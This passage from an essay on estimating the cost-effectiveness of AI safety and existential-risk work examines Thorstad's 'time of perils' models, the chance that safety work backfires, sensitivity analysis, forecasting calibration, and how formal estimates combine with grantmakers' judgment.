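These replies weaken Karnofsky's case against formulas, but they don't justify taking estimates literally. Even if true values had a standard deviation of three powers of ten, correcting for estimation error with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten would reduce an apparent hundredfold advantage to about fortyfold.

### The length of the dangerous period

Estimates that count future people also need an assumption about how long humanity will last. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that people who believe the risk is high should often value reducing it less. In his simplest model, each century of human existence is worth *v*, and each brings the same risk *r* of extinction. A world that has just survived a century can expect *v*/*r* of value, including the century just completed. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction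 *f* raises the chance of getting there by *fr*:

> value of the reduction = f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, because the level of risk cancels out. But removing one basis point of risk is worth 100 times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%, because the future it protects is 100 times shorter.

The career calculator counts 90 billion people as at stake, assuming that dangers other than AI have a 2% chance of ending humanity each generation. If that chance were 20% each century, the number would fall to about 38 billion. A higher chance wouldn't affect estimates that count only people alive today, or the ranking of two AI safety projects that reduce the same risk at the same time.

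The conclusion changes if the danger soon passes. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if that risk is 20% and later falls to 0.1% per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| Permanent | 0.1 centuries |

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to measures that last only a few years, such as a law that a later government repeals. In one scenario, the annual risk is 0.22% for a century and 0.01% afterwards. Halving the risk for five years adds about 29 years of value. If the risk stayed at 0.22% forever, the same measure would add about 2.5 years.

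AI is the main reason to expect a short dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligent AI is a risk humanity faces only once, during the transition, and that a benign system might then protect people from other dangers. It gives a 5% to 10% chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the estimate a subjective judgement. Even with a 10% chance that the danger lasts one century and a 90% chance that it is permanent, the reduction in the table is worth 2.1 centuries, about twenty times its value if the danger is certain to be permanent.

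In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) limited his claim to arguments that don't appeal to AI. Readers of a summary by Harris disagreed about whether the later paper could reasonably leave AI in a footnote. That omission matters a great deal for AI safety. Thorstad shows that a large estimate of the stakes needs an argument that the danger will pass, but he doesn't show that people who expect AI to end the danger are wrong.

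### Work that might do harm

A wide range can still leave out the possibility of harm. NunoSempere's range for the risk that AI safety work has removed, for example, contains only positive values. If work has a chance *p* of doing good worth *b*, and otherwise does harm worth *h*, then:

> expected effect = p × b − (1 − p) × h

Work with an 80% chance of a benefit of 1 has an expected effect of 0.8 if failures are harmless, 0.6 if they do as much harm as successes do good, zero if they do four times as much, and less than zero beyond that. In Rethink Priorities' default AI safety programme, harm cancels an eighth of the benefit. It would cancel 43% if failures did as much harm as successes do good, and all of it if they did 2.3 times as much.

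In a comment on Hazem's calculator, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that work on AI is rarely neutral. In his view, even nonsense does harm by taking up attention, and researchers who exaggerate their progress feed false hope. Michael Dickens advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain why earlier work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. He considered this more important than adjusting a model's inputs. If failures are as harmful as successes are useful, rejecting half of the harmful projects in advance raises the average effect of the remaining projects from 0.6 to 0.78.

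NunoSempere suggests favouring work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, and adds that drawing further attention to AI's power may make little difference by now.

### Ways to reduce the error

Ranges discourage people from treating a rough guess as a fact, but the pessimistic end of a range can create false confidence. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* points out that a pessimistic scenario usually just lowers the inputs already in the model. It still leaves out costs that nobody listed and ways the project could backfire.

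*Sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time to find out which matter most. If an estimate is the product of five independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three, learning one exactly reduces the estimate's uncertainty only from a factor of 12 to a factor of nine. If one of the five is instead uncertain by a factor of 30, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 57. Learning the other four exactly would reduce that to 30, while learning only the most uncertain one would reduce it to nine. In AI safety, the most uncertain input is usually the fraction of risk that the work removes, which is also the hardest to investigate.

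Pairwise comparisons avoid some of this uncertainty because errors common to both projects cancel. If two projects' estimates share four of their five factors, the ratio of their values is uncertain by a factor of five, compared with 32 if they shared none. Comparisons can also expose inconsistent opinions. Someone who rates A at five times B, and B at four times C, should rate A at 20 times C. But knowing that A is better than B doesn't show whether either is worth funding.

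An estimator can learn whether her ranges are too narrow by making forecasts and checking them against what happens. If only half of her 90% ranges contain the truth, each uncertainty she put at a factor of three should have been a factor of about 15, and the product of five such independent estimates is uncertain by a factor of 400 instead of 12. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recommended practising on forecasts, though Amodei doubted that the skill would carry over to the real world. Practice can improve guesses about whether a bill will pass or a fellow will find a job, but forecasts can't be used to check estimates of how much risk a law removed.

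Publishing a model lets other people find its mistakes. A reader corrected Hazem's 33-fold error after nearly six weeks, and GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the best-known sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. Readers can catch a false citation or bad arithmetic much more easily than a bad guess about tractability, for which there is no correct figure to look up.

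### Estimates and judgment

The strongest argument for using estimates is that projects may differ in impact by factors of 100, and intuition often fails to register such differences. Even very noisy estimates can detect them. If one project is truly 100 times better than another, and the two estimates have independent errors of 1.5 powers of ten, the better project gets the higher estimate 83% of the time. If it is three times better, that happens only 59% of the time. The optimizer's curse affects intuitive judgment too, because a donor who follows her gut feeling will tend to choose the project she has most overrated.

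The best argument for relying on judgment is that an experienced grantmaker knows things that no formula includes, such as how a founder handled an earlier failure. Amodei compared detailed expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle. He thought that people who achieve a lot have a good sense of which effects are large and rarely multiply probabilities. Another commenter cited an experiment in which people who had to give reasons for their ratings of jam agreed less with experts than people who only tasted it. But people know at once whether they like a jam, while grantmakers never find out how much risk a grant removed. Grantmakers' judgment is more trustworthy on questions where they get feedback, such as whether a team will finish its work.

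Karnofsky later defended *cluster thinking*, in which a decision-maker consults several perspectives and limits the influence of any uncertain one. If nine models estimate a project's value at 1 and a tenth estimates it at 1,000, the average is about 101, almost all of it due to the tenth. Under cluster thinking, the other nine could outweigh it. Karnofsky argued that successful forecasting systems work this way, but a commenter replied that those systems combine predictions, not decisions. Limiting a model's influence also risks ignoring it when it is right. Correcting each model for its likely error seems better, since a large estimate then counts when the evidence behind it is strong. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving cites the curse as one reason he still favours *worldview diversification*, dividing money among several outlooks instead of giving it all to the one with the highest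 estimate.

Estimates and judgment are most useful together when their errors are independent. Suppose a calculation and a grantmaker's judgment both put a project at 100 times the typical one, each with an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, averaging the two reduces the error to 1.06, and the corrected value rises from four times typical to about nine. If the grantmaker saw the calculation first and deferred to it, the corrected value stays at four times typical.
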